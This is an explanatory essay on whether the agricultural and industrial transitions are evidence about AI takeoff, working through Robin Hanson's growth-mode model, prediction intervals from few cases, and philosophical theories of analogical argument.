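# When past economic transitions count as evidence about AI takeoff

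## What does it mean to argue from past economic transitions to AI?

The world economy has twice moved to a lasting and much higher rate of growth, first after people took up farming and again after industrialisation began in Britain in the late eighteenth century. Economists and AI researchers often cite these two changes when they forecast the effects of advanced AI. The simplest argument is that AI may be a change of the same kind, so growth may rise greatly again. In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, the economists Trammell and Korinek (2023) give a cautious version of this argument. They note that growth sped up with the Industrial Revolution and write that "we have no reason to insist that it cannot accelerate again".

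In July 2026, more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including sixteen Nobel laureates, signed a statement on AI and the economy. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's announcement, *We Must Act Now* (2026), warns of a transformation larger than the Industrial Revolution and on a vastly shorter timeline. This warning uses the Industrial Revolution only as a point of comparison. An argument from the Industrial Revolution to AI would use a fact about the former as a reason to expect something about the latter.

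### Growth rates and doubling times

Gross world product is the market value of everything the world economy produces in a year. Long-run series such as Our World in Data's *GDP growth over the very long run* adjust it for inflation and differences in living costs, and go back to the year 1. Its growth rate is the percentage by which it increases from one year to the next. Because growth compounds, it is often easier to think in terms of doubling time, which is how long a quantity takes to double at its current growth rate. At 3% a year, roughly today's rate for the world as a whole, output doubles in ln 2 / ln 1.03, or about 23 years. At 30% a year, it doubles in about 2.6 years and quadruples in just over five.

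*Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson 2021), a report for the grant-maker then named Open Philanthropy, sets the threshold for "explosive growth" at 30% a year. In the data it cites, annual growth in gross world product first passed 0.03% around 5000 BCE, 0.3% around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. At those rates, gross world product doubles in about 2,300, 230 and 23 years respectively.

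A growth mode is a long period in which the economy grows at a roughly steady rate. The three modes usually listed are foraging, farming and industry. A transition is the change from one mode to a faster one. AI takeoff is the period in which AI goes from having modest effects to transforming research and the economy, however quickly that happens. Some authors use the word more narrowly. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) uses "take-off" to mean the phase in which AI improves itself until it is far beyond human ability.

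Total output and output per person can behave very differently, and much confusion comes from treating them as interchangeable. Growth in gross world product has sped up over the past ten thousand years. Output per person at the technological frontier, usually represented by the United States, has grown at a steady rate of roughly 2% a year for about 150 years. People cite these two facts to support opposite forecasts.

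### The two past transitions

*Let's go fishing*, an analysis of how small-scale societies feed themselves, counts at least eleven regions where people independently domesticated plants or animals, and dates the earliest domestic cereals to about 12,000 to 11,000 years ago. The transition to farming was slow by modern standards. According to the anthropologists Longman and Shaw (2025), in *Homo sapiens, industrialisation and the environmental mismatch hypothesis*, farming reached southern Europe some 8,000 years ago and northern Europe only about 4,000 years ago. Farmers produced surpluses, settled in larger communities and multiplied faster than foragers had. Most of the extra output went to supporting a larger population. The economist Halperin, in *Macrohistory in Six Facts*, describes how this worked in later agrarian England, where wages stagnated for centuries. Whenever wages rose,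 more children survived, and the larger population pushed wages back towards subsistence.

Industrialisation gradually broke that pattern. Britain mechanised, people left the land for factory towns, and Manchester's population grew sixfold between 1771 and 1831. The economist Clancy (2026), in *Is the Industrial Revolution a good precedent for explosive economic growth today?*, gives the figures on which the argument usually rests. From 1252 to 1652, British output per person grew by about 0.07% a year. Growth then accelerated, and by 1850 it had settled at about 1.02% a year, roughly fifteen times the old rate. Historians dispute how reliable such figures are, and the problem is worse for earlier periods.

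"Two jumps" may also not be the right description. World growth passed 0.3% around 1400, well before the factories. Holden Karnofsky's Cold Takes post *A note on historical economic growth* contrasts a series of distinct growth modes with one long acceleration, in which more ideas led to more output, more output to more people, and more people to more ideas. Karnofsky thinks growth could plausibly speed up again this century on either reading, but he finds the case somewhat weaker if history consists of separate modes, since there is no strong reason for a series of modes to follow any particular pattern.

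### Laying the argument out

An argument by analogy uses a known case, the source, to draw a conclusion about a less known one, the target. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives the standard form, in which the source resembles the target in certain known respects and has some further feature, and we conclude that the target has that feature too, or one like it. The philosopher Mary Hesse set such arguments out in two columns, and the argument from past economic transitions to AI fits her layout well enough.

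| | Source: farming and industry | Target: AI takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Known similarities | New methods changed a large part of all production | AI has uses in every sector of the economy |
| | Growth had been roughly steady for centuries beforehand | Frontier growth per person has been roughly steady for about 150 years |
| Known differences | People remained necessary for nearly all production | The AI that forecasters have in mind could do nearly all work itself |
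| | New methods spread with people, seeds and machines | Developers can copy software at almost no cost |
| Not yet known | More output fed more people, who had more ideas | More output may pay for more AI systems, which may produce more ideas |
| Inferred feature | Growth rose many times over and stayed higher | Growth may rise many times over and stay higher |

John Maynard Keynes called the similarities between two cases the positive analogy, the differences the negative analogy, and whatever nobody has yet established about the target case (here, AI) the neutral analogy. A difference need not weaken the conclusion. If machines could do all the work, growth might well rise further than it did with steam, because the supply of workers would no longer limit it.

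How much support such a table gives varies enormously. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how engineers have predicted the stresses in a planned structure from a model made of water pipes, because the same equations govern both. Thomas Reid's argument in 1785 that the other planets might have inhabitants was much weaker. He pointed out that, like the Earth, they orbit the sun, turn on an axis and, in several cases, have moons. Those similarities were real, but nobody has found inhabitants. A long list of shared features gives little support unless those features helped to produce the inferred one in the source case.

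One way of filling in the table makes the conclusion true by definition. Growiec and Prettner quote Karnofsky's 2016 definition of transformative AI as AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or more significant than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. Anyone who adopts that definition can say with certainty that transformative AI will transform the economy, without using any evidence from the history of farming and industry. It remains an open question whether any AI that people build will meet the definition.

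### Four conclusions that people draw

People who cite the past transitions draw at least four different conclusions from them, often in the same breath.

The most modest argument from past transitions is that growth could accelerate again. Davidson holds that without a deeper understanding of what drives growth, it would be strange to rule out another increase. A contributor to Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, a debate on AI and explosive growth, makes the same use of the transition to farming, and also cites the double-digit growth that China, South Korea and others achieved while catching up with richer countries. The contributor thinks these precedents rule out very low starting probabilities, so we have to examine the arguments about AI on their merits. This is a sensible but limited use of history, because a rise in world growth from 3% to 4% would also be an acceleration.

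It is far harder to infer from the same events how much growth will rise, and when. If output per person now grows at 2% a year, a fifteenfold rise in the growth rate, like Britain's, would take it to 30%. Clancy instead measures Britain's acceleration relative to the normal year-to-year variation in growth, which was large before industrialisation and is small today. An acceleration of the same size by that measure would bring growth in frontier economies to about 2.8%. The two forecasts differ by a factor of more than ten, although both are based on the same event. Robin Hanson's extrapolation from the growth modes gives even faster growth, with a doubling time of weeks.

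Forecasts that rely less on the distant past also vary widely. The Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won’t live in an ‘AI economy’* (2026) reports scenarios published by Anthropic in which output grows by 2.4%, 5.4% or 15.4% a year. The White House's *The Revolution of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a chapter of the annual Economic Report of the President, collects studies in which AI raises the level of output by about 1% to 45%, most over ten years. Even the top of that range adds less than four percentage points to annual growth. All of those studies assume that AI only partly replaces human labour. For AI that could do every human task, the chapter cites a model by Hanson with growth of 45% a year.

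A claim about how much AI will raise growth can also be limited to a particular period. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, the economists Moll and Imas (2026) believe that an explosion in AI capabilities is already under way, but think growth above 10% is extremely unlikely in the next ten to fifteen years. They suggest 4–5% as a more reasonable baseline for that period and make no claim about 2080 or 2100.

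People also use past transitions to estimate how much warning they would have before AI's largest effects. Korinek, one of the organisers of the July 2026 statement, says in the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's announcement that societies had decades to adapt to each of steam, electricity and computers, but may have only a few years to adapt to AI. A reader of Clancy's figures could instead expect more time, since British growth took about two centuries to reach its new rate. But evidence that an economy will reach 30% growth does not show whether growth will rise over forty years or suddenly.

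Growth might not accelerate before the danger arrives. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects growth to stay near 5% a year until a sudden catastrophe kills everyone. On that view, growth statistics give no warning. They are also an unreliable warning because productivity gains can come long after the investments that produce them. According to the White House chapter, many of the productivity gains of the 1990s came from investments made in the 1970s and 1980s.

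Even very strong evidence of faster growth would not settle who gains from it. Industrialisation made some countries rich and left others far behind, a split historians call the Great Divergence, and the White House chapter discusses whether AI could lead to a second one. Within the industrialising countries, the gains were slow to arrive. Longman and Shaw write that living standards generally deteriorated, and sickness and death rates rose, until the early twentieth century. In the models that Trammell and Korinek review, full automation of production raises growth dramatically while workers' share of income falls towards zero, and wages may rise or fall. Anthropic's fastest scenario includes 12% unemployment.

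### What makes something evidence

To handle these differences, we define a fact as evidence for a hypothesis if it is more probable when the hypothesis is true than when it is false. The likelihood ratio measures how many times more probable it is.

Suppose a neighbour's car is missing on a Saturday morning, and you wonder whether the neighbour has gone away for the weekend. Say the chance of the car being missing is 90% if the neighbour has gone away and 30% if not, since the neighbour may just be out shopping. The likelihood ratio is 90/30, or 3, so you multiply your earlier odds by 3. If you had put the odds of a weekend away at one to four (a probability of 20%), they are now three to four (about 43%). The missing car doesn't help you work out whether the neighbour drove to the coast or to the hills, because it would be missing in both cases, which makes that likelihood ratio 1.

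The two past accelerations are strong evidence against the idea that growth rates never change much, and so against treating 150 years of steady 2% growth as a law of nature. A more serious rival view is that growth sped up for as long as extra output led to extra people, and that this loop broke in the late nineteenth century, when richer families began to have fewer children. Davidson accepts that account and argues that AI could close the loop again, with AI systems in place of people. A sceptic can accept the same account and deny that AI will do this. Both expect exactly the growth rates we have seen, so that record hardly favours either. Deciding between them requires evidence about whether AI can play the part that growing populations once played.

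The earlier odds also matter. If two people see the same evidence, with a ratio of 3, but one starts at odds of one to a hundred and the other at even odds, they finish at about 3% and 75%. Asterisk's *Why can’t technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) suggests that something like this explains why the two camps remain far apart even when they have an incentive to find common ground, because they may differ less in their beliefs about AI than in the beliefs they started from.

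The main difficulty is that AI takeoff has no complete past instance. Every forecast therefore has to draw on something else, even when the forecaster dislikes historical analogies. The Bennett School of Public Policy article, which is sceptical of an "AI economy", compares Anthropic's scenarios with the spread of broadband in the 1990s and with China's rise. Halperin says forecasters can anchor either on the last 150 years, in which growth at the frontier has been constant, or on the longer run of history, in which world growth has sped up. A forecaster who expects another century of 2% growth is also arguing from the past, but from a more recent part of it.

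## What does the best-known calculation from past growth say?

The best-known calculation from past transitions is in the economist Robin Hanson's *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998). Hanson describes economic history as a short series of growth modes and works out how much faster each mode was than the one before it. He calculates that after one more transition of the same kind, the world economy would double about every two weeks, probably starting within a century. On Cold Takes, Karnofsky calls this the main attempt he knows of to explore the question.

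Hanson's forecast has changed since he first announced the idea to a mailing list in *Long-Run Growth Trends* (1998), where he put the next doubling time between one month and four years. The figures below come from the revision of 3 May 2000, which gives a doubling time of weeks. It concludes that the world economy "will likely see" a dramatic change, with a doubling time "perhaps as short as two weeks". Hanson replaced that revision in October 2000, and the later wording is bolder about speed but otherwise more cautious. In the later conclusion, which Cold Takes quotes, the economy "could see" such a change, with a doubling time of "roughly two weeks or less". In a later abstract, Hanson writes that the record "weakly suggests" a doubling time "measured in days, not years".

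### Two million years in 54 data points

Nobody has direct figures for world output before the last century or two, so the economic historian Brad De Long worked from population estimates. Before industrialisation, extra output mostly fed extra people, so population size is a fair guide to the size of the economy. De Long then used the rate of population growth to estimate output per person.

Hanson uses De Long's preferred series but replaces its oldest figures, which came from a single forty-year-old source. The replacements are two newer estimates, of about ten thousand humans around two million BCE and about half a million around 750,000 BCE. The resulting series has 54 data points over two million years, most of them population estimates that De Long or Hanson converted into output. The unit of output is the number of people the world's output could have kept alive at subsistence.

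### Fitting the growth modes

Hanson's simpler model adds up several exponential curves, as if a few economies had existed side by side from the beginning, each doubling at its own fixed pace. The fast ones start out too small to visibly affect total output, which grows at the pace of the largest. In time a faster one overtakes it, and growth in the total rises to match.

Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, points out that the sum of exponentials, taken literally, implies that the growth processes behind farming and industry were already at work among our ape-like ancestors two million years ago, and took different lengths of time to reach a noticeable size. That is hard to believe, because an industrial sector that doubled every 15 years would have been about 10²³⁹ times smaller in 10,000 BCE than in 1903. The sum of exponentials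 is better read as a convenient description of the curve than as an explanation of what caused it.

Hanson chooses the starting sizes and doubling times that minimize the errors, measured on a logarithmic scale. With four exponentials, the average error is 1.8%. He compares this with a hyperbola, a curve on which the growth rate rises with the size of the economy until output becomes infinite at a finite date. The best-fitting hyperbola reaches infinity in 2004 and has an average error of 10%. The comparison favors the exponentials, because Hanson can adjust eight numbers to fit four exponentials but far fewer to fit a simple hyperbola. A commenter makes this complaint in the LessWrong discussion *Phase transitions and AGI*.

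Hanson has to add an extra mode to the sum between farming and industry. It has a doubling time of 58 years and dominates from 1730 to 1903, but it doesn't correspond to anything historians would recognise as a separate way of life. It seems to be needed to slow the transition, since a plain sum moves from one mode to the next faster than the world industrialised.

To get rid of it, Hanson combines the modes with a formula that economists use for inputs that can partly replace each other, called a constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) function. If x is the output of the old mode and y that of the new one, total output is

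(xᵃ + yᵃ)^(1/a)

The number a controls how sharp the transition is. With a = 1, the formula is the plain sum again. As a becomes very large, total output approaches the larger of x and y, so the economy's switch from one growth rate to the other becomes nearly instantaneous. As a falls towards zero, the switch takes longer.

This is because the formula makes the economy's growth rate a weighted average of the two modes' rates, with weights xᵃ and yᵃ. Suppose the new mode has become 16 times as large as the old one. If a = 1, the new mode's rate gets 94% of the weight. If a = 2.4, it gets 99.9%. If a = 0.094, it gets only 56%, so the old mode still holds growth down.

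Hanson finds those last two values, 2.4 for the transition to farming and 0.094 for the transition to industry. He thinks they make sense. Farmers and hunters competed for the same land and labour, so farming mostly replaced hunting. Farming and industry helped each other, because better farming freed workers for factories and better industry improved farm tools.

With this combination formula, Hanson needs only three exponentials, and the average error is 1.7%. Hanson prefers this model to the sum model. Both have eight adjustable numbers, and the combination model's total squared error is 8.5% smaller, which is a modest gain.

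The table gives the fitted doubling times and the number of times the doubling time halved at each transition. For example, farming's doubling time of 909 years is about 1/246 of foraging's 224,000 years, which is about 7.9 halvings.

| Growth mode | Doubling time, sum model | Halvings since previous mode | Doubling time, combination model | Halvings since previous mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brain size | 34 million years | | 34 million years | |
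| Foraging | 230,000 years | 7.2 | 224,000 years | 7.3 |
| Farming | 860 years | 8.1 | 909 years | 7.9 |
| Unnamed | 58 years | 3.9 | | |
| Industry | 15 years | 1.9 | 6.3 years | 7.2 |

The top row comes from the growth of the largest animal brains over the last 550 million years, not from the 54 data points. Hanson added it to have something to compare foraging with. In the fossil record, the mass of the largest animal doubled about every 70 million years and brain size relative to body size doubled about every 50 million, which together imply that the largest brain doubled every 34 million years. Hanson concedes that this is "not obviously a growth in world product", but it supplies one of his three halvings in the combination model.

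The bottom row is also odd. Its doubling time of 6.3 years means growth of almost 12% a year, which the world economy has never come near. According to Hanson, the transition to industry is still under way, and the industrial mode only overtakes the old one in 2020. The computer scientist Hal Finney (2000), in *Re: Singulatarian in Spite of Myself?*, a reply to an earlier draft, at first took the date for a misprint. He doubted that farming could still outweigh industry, or that industry could keep doubling every 6.3 years. In his May text, Hanson explains the date by counting much of the non-farming economy as part of the "old" mode. He suggests that the new mode may be the spread of knowledge through networks of specialists, since the number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since 1750 and the number of American engineers about every 10. He calls the evidence for this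 weak. A commenter in *Phase transitions and AGI* gives a simpler explanation, that countries industrialised at different times and a single world curve merges their transitions into one long one.

### From the fit to a forecast

Nothing so far implies another transition. To forecast one, Hanson assumes that a faster mode is possible and that its features are "drawn again from the same constant-in-time distributions" as those of earlier modes. The assumption covers both how much the doubling time falls and how much the economy grows before the next mode arrives. The few transitions we have seen are treated as samples from these distributions.

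In the combination model, industry doubles every 6.3 years, or about 329 weeks. If the next transition halves this doubling time 7.2, 7.3 or 7.9 times, as earlier transitions did, the economy will double every 2.3, 2.1 or 1.3 weeks. Hanson calls this "a remarkably precise estimate of an amazingly fast growth rate". At a doubling time of 2.3 weeks, output would grow nearly seven-millionfold in a year.

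The sum model starts from a doubling time of 15 years and applies each of four past speedups to it. The resulting doubling times are 0.05 (under three weeks), 0.1, 1 and 4 years. Both models fit the record almost equally well, yet the longest forecast from the sum model is about 90 times the longest from the combination model. The main reason is that the sum model includes a growth mode with a 58-year doubling time, which splits one large step from farming to industry into two smaller ones.

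To estimate the date, Hanson asks when industry will have doubled the economy as many times as earlier modes did. The number of doublings might be similar across modes because a new mode is impossible until the economy reaches a certain size or density, or because a larger economy makes more attempts at finding one. These ideas give the premise about timing a rough mechanism, but there is none for the premise that each mode should be a hundred or more times faster than the last.

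Hanson gets ten dates, depending on the model, the earlier mode he compares industry with, and how he counts doublings.

| Method | Compared with earlier economic modes | Compared with animal brains |
|---|---|---|
| Sum model, growth each mode added to world product | 1963, 2032, 2066 | 2162 |
| Combination model, growth each mode added to world product | 1976, 1996 | 2072 |
| Combination model, doublings of a mode while it dominates | 2067, 2075 | 2120 |

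Three of the ten dates have passed, and no new growth mode arrived at any of them. All three had already passed when Hanson wrote the May revision, so he knew they were misses. No date fell between 2000 and 2026, and the next is 2032, so the years since publication provide no evidence about the timing forecast.

The two ways of counting give different dates because Hanson's combination model has industry adding to output long before it dominates. By 2000, industry had raised world product by more than 9.2 doublings above what the earlier modes alone would have produced, against 8.9 for foraging and 7.6 for farming. On that count the next transition is late, and Hanson says in *Flexible Law Wins*, on the blog Overcoming Bias, that we are "already overdue". If the count starts only when industry overtakes the old mode in 2020, then 7.6 doublings of 6.3 years each take 48 years, which puts the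 next transition in the late 2060s. The data can't show whether a transition is overdue or forty years off, because the two answers differ only in how they count doublings.

Hanson has restated the forecast several times. In a 2004 essay, *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing*, which Finney (2004) reposted to a mailing list, he expects a new growth mode within about seventy years, with the economy doubling every seven to sixteen days. In *Testing My Growth Model*, also on Overcoming Bias, he expects the economy to double "every month or faster" within a century or so.

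He also sketches a transition as gradual as industrialisation, in which growth is 6% in 2040, 8% in 2042, 14% in 2043, 50% in 2044 and 500% in 2046. In the combination formula, the length of a transition depends on a and on the gap between the old and new growth rates. With a = 0.094, industry's weight in the growth rate takes about 430 years to rise from 10% to 90%. With the same a and a new mode that doubles every 2.3 weeks, the same rise takes about three years. The transition is short mostly because the new mode is assumed to be fast, so anyone who doubts the 2.3-week doubling time has no separate reason to accept the three years.

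Hanson brings in AI only after this arithmetic, when he looks for something that could make such growth possible. In the 2004 essay he argues that new energy sources or space colonies would not be enough, because we spend little of our income on energy and land, whereas about 70% of world income pays for human labour. Machines that could do nearly all human work would remove that cost. This argument is about causes and does not depend on the count of past growth modes.

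### How well have the models predicted?

To check the method, Hanson refits both models using only data up to 1900 and calculates how much world product should have grown by 2000. The sum model gives a factor of 35 and the combination model a factor of 22. The actual factor in his data was 37.

The sum model did very well here. Growth around 1903 was about 2.9% a year in Hanson's full fit, and carrying that rate forward would have predicted growth by a factor of about 18. The combination model, which Hanson prefers, did only slightly better than this extrapolation. Its main mistake was to place the handover to industry in 2060 instead of 2020. Its estimate of the industrial mode's doubling time was close, at 6.4 years compared with 6.3 with the full data. Hanson concludes that growth rates are easier to estimate than dates.

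The agreement between 6.4 and 6.3 is less impressive than it looks, however, because both are estimates of a growth rate that the economy has yet to reach. We now have a quarter of a century of further evidence on whether it is heading there. With Hanson's fitted values, world product should have grown by a factor of about 2.7 between 2000 and 2019 in the combination model, and about 2.4 in the sum model. Roodman reports that it doubled. Part of the gap comes from measurement, since De Long's preferred series multiplies growth since 1800 by an extra factor of four to allow for better products. If that adjustment were spread evenly over two centuries, it would raise the actual figure to about 2.3. This is close to the sum model but still well short of the combination model, in which growth should be climbing towards 12% a year.

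A more serious problem with the test on data up to 1900 is that industrialisation was well under way by then, so the models only had to follow a transition that had already begun. Forecasting AI takeoff from the same record means predicting a transition before it starts. A closer test would give the models data only from the foraging and farming eras and check whether they predict industrialisation.

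Hanson does not run this test, but his table has the necessary numbers. Before industry, the combination model has two transitions to use, in which the doubling time halved 7.3 and 7.9 times. Applied to farming's doubling time of 909 years, these predict that the next mode will double every 5.8 or 3.8 years. The fitted value is 6.3 years and the observed one about 15, so the forecast is somewhat too fast but of the right order of magnitude, which is a success for such a crude method. The forecast of the date is much worse. Foraging lasted 8.9 doublings, and if farming had lasted as many, industry would have taken over around the year 3200. Using the 16 doublings of animal brains moves the date to around 9700. Because a farming doubling takes about nine centuries, even an error of one or two doublings, which is small on a logarithmic scale, shifts the predicted date by roughly 900 to 1,800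 years.

In *Testing My Growth Model*, Hanson proposes a different check, against archaeology. If foraging was a single growth mode, growth should have picked up smoothly between about 100,000 and 5,000 years ago, without the separate revolution in human behaviour that many archaeologists once placed 50,000 years ago. He cites supporting finds, including stone-tipped spears far older than expected and a 20,000-year-old settlement in Jordan with objects typical of much later sites. These finds make a sudden revolution less likely, but they are evidence of when people first did certain things, and we can infer little from them about how fast the human population was growing.

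### What can so few cases support?

Hanson's range of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks is just the lowest and highest of three results. If we accept his premise that the next transition comes from the same distribution as the earlier ones, we can estimate how far outside that range it might reasonably fall. To do this, we must also assume that the numbers of halvings follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) and are independent of one another.

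The standard tool is a prediction interval, a range that should contain the next draw in, say, nine cases out of ten. It runs from m − h to m + h, where m is the mean of the past values and

h = t × s × √(1 + 1/n)

Here n is the number of past values and s is their standard deviation, which measures how spread out they are. The multiplier t comes from Student's t-distribution and widens the interval, because a few cases give only a rough idea of the true spread. For a 90% interval, t would be 1.64 if we knew the spread exactly, but it is 2.92 with three cases and 6.31 with two.

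For the combination model's 7.3, 7.9 and 7.2 halvings, the steps are as follows.

1. The mean is 22.4 / 3 = 7.47, and the standard deviation is 0.38.
2. h = 2.92 × 0.38 × √(4/3) = 1.28, so the next transition should bring between 6.19 and 8.74 halvings.
3. Dividing 329 weeks by 2^6.19 gives 4.5 weeks, and dividing it by 2^8.74 gives 0.8 weeks.

This is still a precise forecast, but it depends on which cases we include. The next table repeats the calculation for other choices. The last row uses an earlier version of the combination model, from the March 2000 draft that Finney quotes.

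| Past halvings used | Mean | Standard deviation | t | 90% interval, halvings | 90% interval, next doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combination model: 7.3, 7.9, 7.2 | 7.47 | 0.38 | 2.92 | 6.19 to 8.74 | 0.8 to 4.5 weeks |
| Combination model without animal brains: 7.9, 7.2 | 7.55 | 0.49 | 6.31 | 3.72 to 11.38 | 21 hours to 6 months |
| Sum model: 7.2, 8.1, 3.9, 1.9 | 5.28 | 2.88 | 2.35 | −2.32 to 12.87 | 18 hours to 75 years |
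| Combination model, March 2000: 3.4, 7.2, 7.2 | 5.93 | 2.19 | 2.92 | −1.46 to 13.33 | 5 hours to 17 years |

Leaving out animal brains hardly changes the mean, but it leaves only two cases, and the interval widens from a few weeks to almost six months. Two numbers that happen to lie close together are poor evidence that a third will be near them.

The row for the March draft is perhaps the most informative. That draft used the older population figures for prehistory, which split foraging into two modes with doubling times of 1,367,000 and 130,000 years. By May, Hanson had switched to the two newer estimates, the two foraging modes had become one, and animal brains had become the first mode in the series. There were good reasons to use newer data, but the change narrowed the range supported by the three halvings from between five hours and 17 years to less than four weeks. The "remarkable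 precision" of the final forecast depends heavily on two data points about people who lived more than half a million years ago.

The sum model's interval includes a doubling time of 75 years, which means growth of about 0.9% a year, slower than today's. In Hanson's models, growth can only speed up, because a slower mode could never overtake a faster one. The normal distribution does not include this constraint, so it gives a slowdown about a 10% chance. If we require the next mode to be faster, the sum model's interval runs from about 14 hours to about seven years.

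All of these intervals are probably too narrow. They treat the fitted doubling times as exact, although some of those times are based on only a handful of population estimates. The draws are also not independent, because farming's doubling time of 909 years ends one step and starts the next. The combination model's intervals start from an industrial doubling time of 6.3 years, which the economy may never reach. If we use the observed 15 years instead, the doubling time halved only 5.9 times in the transition to industry, and the interval for all three cases becomes about four days to 15 months.

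The forecast that a new mode would be very fast holds up much better. Under the same assumptions, the next mode has a more than 99% chance of reaching Davidson's threshold for explosive growth, 30% a year, with the combination model's three cases. The chance is 97% without animal brains, 90% with the March figures and 77% with the sum model. So someone who accepts Hanson's premise should expect explosive growth from the next transition, but would have little idea whether the economy would then double every week or every year. These percentages apply only if another transition happens, which Hanson assumes.

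## What makes an argument from analogy good evidence?

Hanson's forecast assumes that the next transition will be like the earlier ones. This assumption is an analogy, so more data points or a closer fit would not settle whether to accept it. We first need to know when a likeness between two cases gives us reason to expect a further likeness. Philosophers have proposed several answers. None works as a general rule, but their failures show fairly clearly what to look for in an analogy.

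### Why counting similarities fails

John Stuart Mill gave the most natural answer in 1843, which is that every resemblance not known to be irrelevant "affords some degree of probability" to the conclusion (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). He thought that if two things agree in nine of their ten known properties, and we already know a good deal about both, there is a 90% chance that they agree in any other property.

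Mill's figure depends on how we list the points of comparison. Suppose two planets agree on nine points and differ on one, because only one of them has surface water. The figure is then 90%. If we replace "surface water" with "oceans", "rivers" and "lakes", the planets agree on nine points out of twelve and the figure drops to 75%, although we have learned nothing new about either planet.

The economist Roy Harrod tried to rescue Mill's calculation by treating the known properties as a random sample. But the properties people list are nowhere near a random sample, because an analogy's proponents look for similarities and its critics look for differences.

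The philosopher Peter Achinstein gave an example of a real similarity that provides no support at all. Being the same colour, for swans, has the same logical structure as being the same length, for line segments. In both cases, everything matches itself, if A matches B then B matches A, and if A matches B and B matches C then A matches C. Swans of the same colour often gather in groups, but this doesn't make it even slightly more likely that line segments of the same length do. Mill's exception for resemblances known to be irrelevant covers this case, but it assumes we can already tell which resemblances are relevant, and how we tell is most of what we wanted a theory of analogy to explain.

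The computer scientists Davies and Russell give another example in *A Logical Approach to Reasoning by Analogy*. Suppose someone has examined a single red robin, which has legs longer than its beak and a scratch on its beak. They can reasonably expect the next red robin to have legs longer than its beak, but not to have a scratched beak. The two birds are equally similar in both cases, so the amount of similarity cannot explain why one prediction is good and the other bad.

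### Causes and structure

Mary Hesse, whose two-column layout we used for the argument about AI, proposed three conditions in 1966 for an acceptable argument from analogy. First, the source and target must share observable properties. Second, in the source, those properties must be causally related to the feature we want to infer in the target. Third, the target must not be known to lack the source's essential properties or causal relations. Physicists once worked out how heat spreads by comparing it to a flowing fluid, but this analogy later failed the third condition. The quantity of a fluid stays the same as it flows, whereas nineteenth-century experiments showed that heat can turn into work and back. Hesse considered this an essential difference that made the analogy no longer acceptable.

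Hesse's causal condition excludes the swan argument, since sharing a logical structure does not cause anything to gather in groups. But it also excludes some good arguments. In 1749, Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with electricity in the laboratory, including its colour, crooked path and sulphurous smell. He predicted that metal points would attract lightning, as they attracted electricity. Franklin knew of no causal link between the twelve properties and attraction to metal points. He knew only that they occurred together in the laboratory, which was enough to make the prediction worth testing.

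The word "essential" is also hard to apply, because whether a difference matters depends on what we are trying to infer. A wooden model of a bridge differs from the real bridge in its material. Because of that difference, we can't use the model to predict how much weight the bridge will carry, but we can still use it to see whether the bridge will block the view.

In the psychologist Dedre Gentner's theory, the best match between two cases lines up a connected system of relations, such as a chain of causes, rather than a set of separate features. She calls this quality systematicity. Gentner and her colleagues wrote a computer program, the Structure-Mapping Engine, that searches for the most systematic match.

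This has a lot of experimental support as a description of how people think. Gentner (2025) reports in *Analogy* that once people have two cases in front of them, they prefer to carry over connected systems of relations. But the similarities that bring a case to mind are often more superficial. In one experiment, participants had to write a persuasive analogy for a scenario that matched the plot of a film they had seen, such as *Jurassic Park*. 70% used the film when the scenario also resembled it on the surface, compared with 30% when only the underlying plot matched. So the first comparison that people think of may come to mind because of features that are irrelevant to the prediction.

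Systematicity works less well as a test of evidence. In 1993, the planetary scientist Christopher McKay pointed out that microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, so simple life might exist on Mars. Mars today is freezing, like Antarctica, but 3.5 billion years ago it was probably warmer and so matched Antarctica less completely. If a more systematic match always made a stronger argument, the lakes would be better evidence for life on Mars today than for life on ancient Mars. They should be worse evidence, because cold makes life harder. The extra similarity weakens the argument, and we can see this only because we know how cold affects living things.

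### Starting from the source

The philosopher Paul Bartha starts by asking why the source has the feature we want to infer in the target. *Norton's material theory of analogy* (Bartha 2020) sets two conditions for a good analogical argument. The first, prior association, is a clear connection within the source between the shared features and the feature to be inferred. The second, potential for generalization, means that we have no compelling reason to deny that the same kind of connection could hold in the target. Bartha also wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on analogy, so some of the criticism of Hesse and Gentner above comes from someone with a competing theory.

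To apply these conditions, we spell out the connection and list the features it depends on, which Bartha calls the critical features. We must know that the target has at least one of them, and must not know that it lacks any. A single difference in a critical feature, called a critical disanalogy, is enough to defeat the argument. Other differences do not matter, however many there are.

Bartha illustrates this with geometry. Of all rectangles with the same perimeter, the square has the largest area. By analogy, we might guess that of all boxes with the same total edge length, the cube has the largest volume.

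1. Prove the result about rectangles. If the sides are x and y, and x + y always equals c, the area is x(c − x). Its derivative is c − 2x, which is zero when x = c/2, so both sides are equal.
2. List what the proof uses. It needs a formula for area, a fixed sum of the sides, and a method from calculus for finding a maximum.
3. Look for counterparts in the case of boxes. There is a formula for volume, xyz. The sum x + y + z is fixed. Calculus has a similar method for functions of two variables.

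The guess about cubes is worth pursuing because boxes have everything the proof about rectangles needs. A box has eight corners and a rectangle has four, but the proof doesn't use corners. The guess is also correct, since the volume xy(c − x − y) is largest when x = y = c/3. The analogy passes Bartha's test without this calculation, and we need such a test most when we can't yet check the answer.

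The same procedure gives the right result for Mars. The cold is not part of what allows microbes to survive in Antarctic lakes, so the analogy is no weaker because ancient Mars was warmer.

Bartha defends his test by supposing that we knew only as much about the source as we now know about the target, and had not yet learned that the source has the inferred feature. Dismissing the possibility would have been a mistake, since the source turned out to have the feature. By the same reasoning, we should not dismiss the possibility for the target. This is a persuasive reason to keep an open mind, but it does not show how often cases in that position turn out to have the feature, and we chose this source because it has the feature.

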